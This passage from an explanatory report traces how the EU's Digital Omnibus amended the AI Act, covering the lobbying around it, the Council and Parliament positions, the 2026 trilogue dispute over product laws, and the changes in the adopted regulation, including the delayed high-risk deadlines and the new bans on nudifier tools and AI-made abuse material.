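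The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reported that Apple, TikTok, DIGITALEUROPE and others rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, which also covered lobbying on social media rules. Google, Meta, Dot Europe and BusinessEurope did not respond, and the technology trade association CCIA declined to comment.

BusinessEurope had already denied on the day of the launch that the Commission was giving in to outside pressure. In BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), director general Markus Beyrer called the package a matter of "democratic responsiveness" to European business owners. The reaction of SMEunited, which represents small businesses, supports this view of the delay. SMEunited president Petri Salminen said the Commission had understood that small firms needed clear rules and suitable tools before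 they could start complying, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025).

SMEunited did not support every part of the package. It saw no need to reopen the GDPR completely and had asked for narrower changes, such as simpler information duties and clearer rules on reporting data breaches. It welcomed the single portal for reporting cyberattacks, but warned against weakening the data access that small firms had gained under the Data Act. European demand therefore explains the delay to the AI Act better than it explains the wider privacy changes.

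### Calls to go further

Larger industry groups wanted the Commission to go further. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) said the AI Act delay was necessary to allow time to finish the standards, but also wanted the Act to fit better with existing product laws. Makers of medical devices and machinery already have to control risks under those laws, and the federation proposed checking whether the laws left any AI risks uncovered. This would be a larger change than a delay because it could lead to permanent exemptions from some duties.

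DIGITALEUROPE had similar complaints about the data proposal. It wanted industrial data sharing to be voluntary, and asked lawmakers to exempt customised business contracts from the rules on switching cloud providers. It also argued that a single portal for reporting cyberattacks would save little unless the different laws required the same information by the same deadlines. In its latest membership survey, 8% of companies felt positive about Europe's direction, down from 30% two years earlier. The survey doesn't show how much of this pessimism was due to digital rules.

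CCIA had asked the Commission to delay the AI Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or technical standards became available. The proposal allowed only six months for stand-alone systems and set final dates. In December 2025, CCIA urged national governments not to let digital simplification stall. BusinessEurope wanted lawmakers to strengthen the measures and called for continued cuts.

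In the April plan, the Commission named digital law as one of 12 areas it would review as a priority in 2026 and 2027 for overlaps, contradictions and outdated requirements. It expected the reviews to lead to new legislation or other measures, but did not commit to any of the changes that DIGITALEUROPE or CCIA had requested.

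## How did member states and Parliament change the proposal?

Parliament and the Council accepted the delay to the high-risk rules but replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with fixed dates. They kept several safeguards that the Commission had wanted to remove, exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act, and banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun.

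Lawmakers dealt with the AI proposal before the data proposal because of the 2 August 2026 deadline, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained. If the amendments had come too late, companies would have had to comply from that date and might then have seen the same duties postponed.

### The Council's position

The member states agreed their position on 13 March 2026. They backed the delay but kept only the latest dates in the Commission's bill, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, said the agreement would bring greater legal certainty, in a statement that EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reprinted as *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*.

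With fixed dates, the company with the CV-screening tool knows that its duties begin on 2 December 2027, and the Commission can't bring that date forward. Under the Commission's bill, the duties could have started earlier if the standards had been ready in time. The delay is now as long as the longest one the Commission proposed, although the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep it as short as possible.

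Member states disagreed about the rules for industrial AI. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed a push to ease them, saying that sector laws already covered many products, according to *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026). Parliament asked for the same change, but the Council as a whole resisted it.

### Parliament's position

Early in 2026, almost all of Parliament's political groups criticised the package and warned against weakening protections to the benefit of large technology companies, Ermert reported for the German technology site Heise. At a hearing of the civil liberties committee, members asked who would gain from the changes and whether people's data protection rights would survive them, according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

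The internal market committee had also commissioned a study of the package, *Possible Overlaps Between Different Legal Acts in the Field of Digital Legislation* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), which distinguished administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. Parliament's eventual position on the AI proposal included some of both.

The two committees shared the bill. Their rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position and lead its negotiations, were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party (EPP), and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. The committees adopted a joint text on 18 March. The full Parliament approved its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

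Parliament wanted the same fixed dates for the delayed duties as the Council. It said it wanted guidance and standards to be ready before the duties began. It also called for a ban on "nudifier" systems and for lighter AI Act duties on products already covered by sector laws. It wanted to give companies with generative AI systems already on the market until 2 November 2026 to mark their output, three months less than the Commission had proposed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

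The committees sought a compromise on AI literacy. Their text would have companies support better AI literacy among their staff, while the Commission and member states encouraged it in society at large, according to a note by Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026).

Kokalari presented the position as a mandate for simplification and said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy and overlapping rules. Her argument went beyond giving companies more time to prepare because standards were late, since removing overlaps changes which duties companies have.

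### The dispute over products

The trilogues got stuck on how the AI Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws, a question the Commission's bill had largely left alone. The Act sorts those laws into two lists. Manufacturers of products covered by the first list, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly as well as the product law. For products covered by the second list, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into the product laws over time. Parliament pushed to move laws from the first list to the second.

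Industry saw the first list as "double regulation", as a spokesperson for the German manufacturer Siemens put it. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, said that meaningful simplification would avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs, but she did not say over what period. The Commission had estimated that the whole AI proposal would save at most about €430 million a year. That estimate covers only administrative costs, but the gap is too wide to accept her figure without a method to support it.

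Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who helped lead Parliament's work on the original Act, argued that a complete shift would split one framework into "twelve separate compliance logics", one for each product law on the first list. Different requirements may also need different standards, and the common standards were already late.

The adopted text partly supports both sides. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that the AI Act's requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complement the product laws without duplicating them. It adds that companies could already build their AI checks into existing risk and quality management. But it also acknowledges that the AI Act and the machinery law might overlap. The complaint about double regulation is therefore stronger for paperwork than for the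 protections.

### From breakdown to agreement

Negotiators met on 28 April and talked for 12 hours, but ended early the next day without a deal. They had already agreed on the new dates, but these could not become law without an agreement on products.

Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) accused the EPP and Virkkunen of using a majority with the far right to stall the talks, on orders from Merz and von der Leyen. It said Virkkunen had proposed the two-week pause herself instead of acting as an honest broker. Kokalari said the negotiators needed more time and that the responsibility lay with the Council. The Greens were a party to the dispute and offered no evidence of any orders, though Merz did publicly support the change. Neither Bracy nor the Greens mentioned Dombrovskis in their accounts of the talks.

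Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that companies that "did their homework" now faced regulatory chaos. The old deadline was three months away, and companies could not know whether to prepare for August 2026 or December 2027. Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Benifei who had worked on the Act, warned that stalling the talks could sink the bill and undermine European standard-setting, Bracy reported.

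The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, eight days after the breakdown. The August deadline gave both sides a reason to settle. Parliament won the transfer of machinery to the second list. The other 11 product laws stayed on the first list, as the Council wanted, but with a new procedure for removing duplicate requirements. The Commission welcomed the deal in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) and said the new timetable would help to ensure that standards and other support were in place before the rules applied.

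Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Compared with the March vote, votes in favour fell by 146 and abstentions rose by 151, while only 12 more members voted against. The Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The law firm Garrigues called the publication date "the very last minute" in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*.

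### What the adopted law changed

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Six or 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for embedded ones |
| Content marking by existing systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Remove the duty on companies and leave promotion to governments and the Commission | Companies must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any level |
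| Registration of systems that suppliers exempt themselves | Abolish | Keep, with less information |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Allow for all AI where "necessary" | Allow for all AI where "strictly necessary" |
| AI Office | Sole supervisor where one company makes both model and system, and for AI in the largest platforms | The same, extended to companies in one group, with more exceptions for national authorities |
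| Sandboxes | EU-level sandbox from 2028 | EU-level sandbox optional, national ones due by 2 August 2027 |
| Machinery | No transfer | Requirements move to the machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Nudifiers and AI-made child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Critics got much of what they wanted on registration. Suppliers that exempt their own systems must still register them in the EU database, but the entries no longer have to include a summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where they sell the systems. Journalists and campaigners will be able to see that a company has claimed an exemption but not how it justified it, though authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

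Lawmakers kept the stricter test on sensitive data for all AI systems, although the data protection authorities had asked for it only for high-risk ones. For other systems, the adopted text also requires the bias to be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This comes close to the limit the authorities had wanted.

The literacy duty is weaker than before but still binding. Removing it was the largest saving the Commission had forecast from the AI proposal, and companies that must still take measures will not save the full amount.

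The AI Office gained wider responsibilities and detailed powers to inspect business premises, order companies to explain their systems, and impose fines and daily penalty payments. National authorities continue to supervise areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control and the courts. If one of them suspects that a company supervised by the AI Office has broken the rules, it can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. The law calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU budget, so it does not guarantee the 53 extra staff the Commission thought necessary.

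### Where lawmakers went further

The machinery transfer is the largest concession to industry that the Commission had not proposed. Machines will still face AI requirements, which the Commission must write into the machinery law. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and give a consistent level of protection. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for other embedded systems begin. Until separate standards exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

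Some of the AI Act's protections may still be lost. The requirements that the Commission must carry over cover how manufacturers design, document and monitor their systems. They leave out the Act's duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, including an employer's duty to inform workers before introducing one, such as a factory robot they will work beside.

For the remaining product laws, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify AI Act requirements that it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. It will set these limits through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that Parliament or the Council can block. The regulation forbids any limit that would lower the AI Act's overall level of protection. The practical effect depends on how the Commission judges equivalence, and the requirements it limits could be very different for medical devices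 and lifts.

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, the test that makes many embedded systems high-risk, and this change, unlike the delay, is permanent. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that only shortens the wait for a lift would normally be excluded, but software that could make the doors close on a passenger would still count.

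Parliament and the Council also added two prohibitions. The first covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists these bans first in its summary of the law, before the simplification measures.

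A supplier breaks the rules if it sells a system intended for making the banned intimate or child sexual abuse material. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards against this. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its maker never meant it for this use. Users break the rules only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish depictions and leaves room for medical uses. The ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for cartoonish depictions, but it allows legitimate testing of safeguards where national law provides a defence.

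### Reactions to the law

After the law was adopted, the digital rights network EDRi said in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the law had weakened the AI Act before key safeguards fully applied, and called the wider package "a deregulation agenda sold as simplification". This criticism is fair on the delay and the narrower safety test, but EDRi gives too little weight to the new bans and to the registration and data safeguards that lawmakers restored.

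Industry, by contrast, found the simplification drive too slow, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. Changing the rules also creates work. Garrigues expected many organisations to have to revisit their compliance plans, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advised businesses to update theirs. The companies that had prepared earliest for August 2026 had the most to redo, and the Commission's savings estimate did not include that cost.

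### The state of play in December 2026

The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, the same day the extra time for existing generative AI systems to mark their output ran out. The data proposal is much further from becoming law. The Council announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and clarify the rules on coded data instead. Member states have thus rejected the change that the data protection authorities opposed most strongly, but they still want to ease the use of data for AI training and modernise the cookie rules.

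Helen McEntee, the Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, said the Council's position would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, which it must do before trilogues can begin. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in early December that Parliament's negotiations on the bill had paused because of disagreements within the EPP, its largest group.

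The April plan scheduled the Commission's separate review of digital law as a whole, the "digital fitness check", for 2026 and 2027. The Commission had promised in 2025 to assess the AI Act, among other laws, so companies could face further amendments around the time the postponed duties begin.

The law leaves the problem of late standards unresolved. When Parliament and the Council signed it in July 2026, they still gave late standards as a reason for the delay, but they set no deadline for them. The Commission must have the standards and other support ready "in due time". It must also request further standards that would let manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their product laws together, adding to the work of bodies that had already missed one deadline. Guidance on combining the Act with product laws is due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September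 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.
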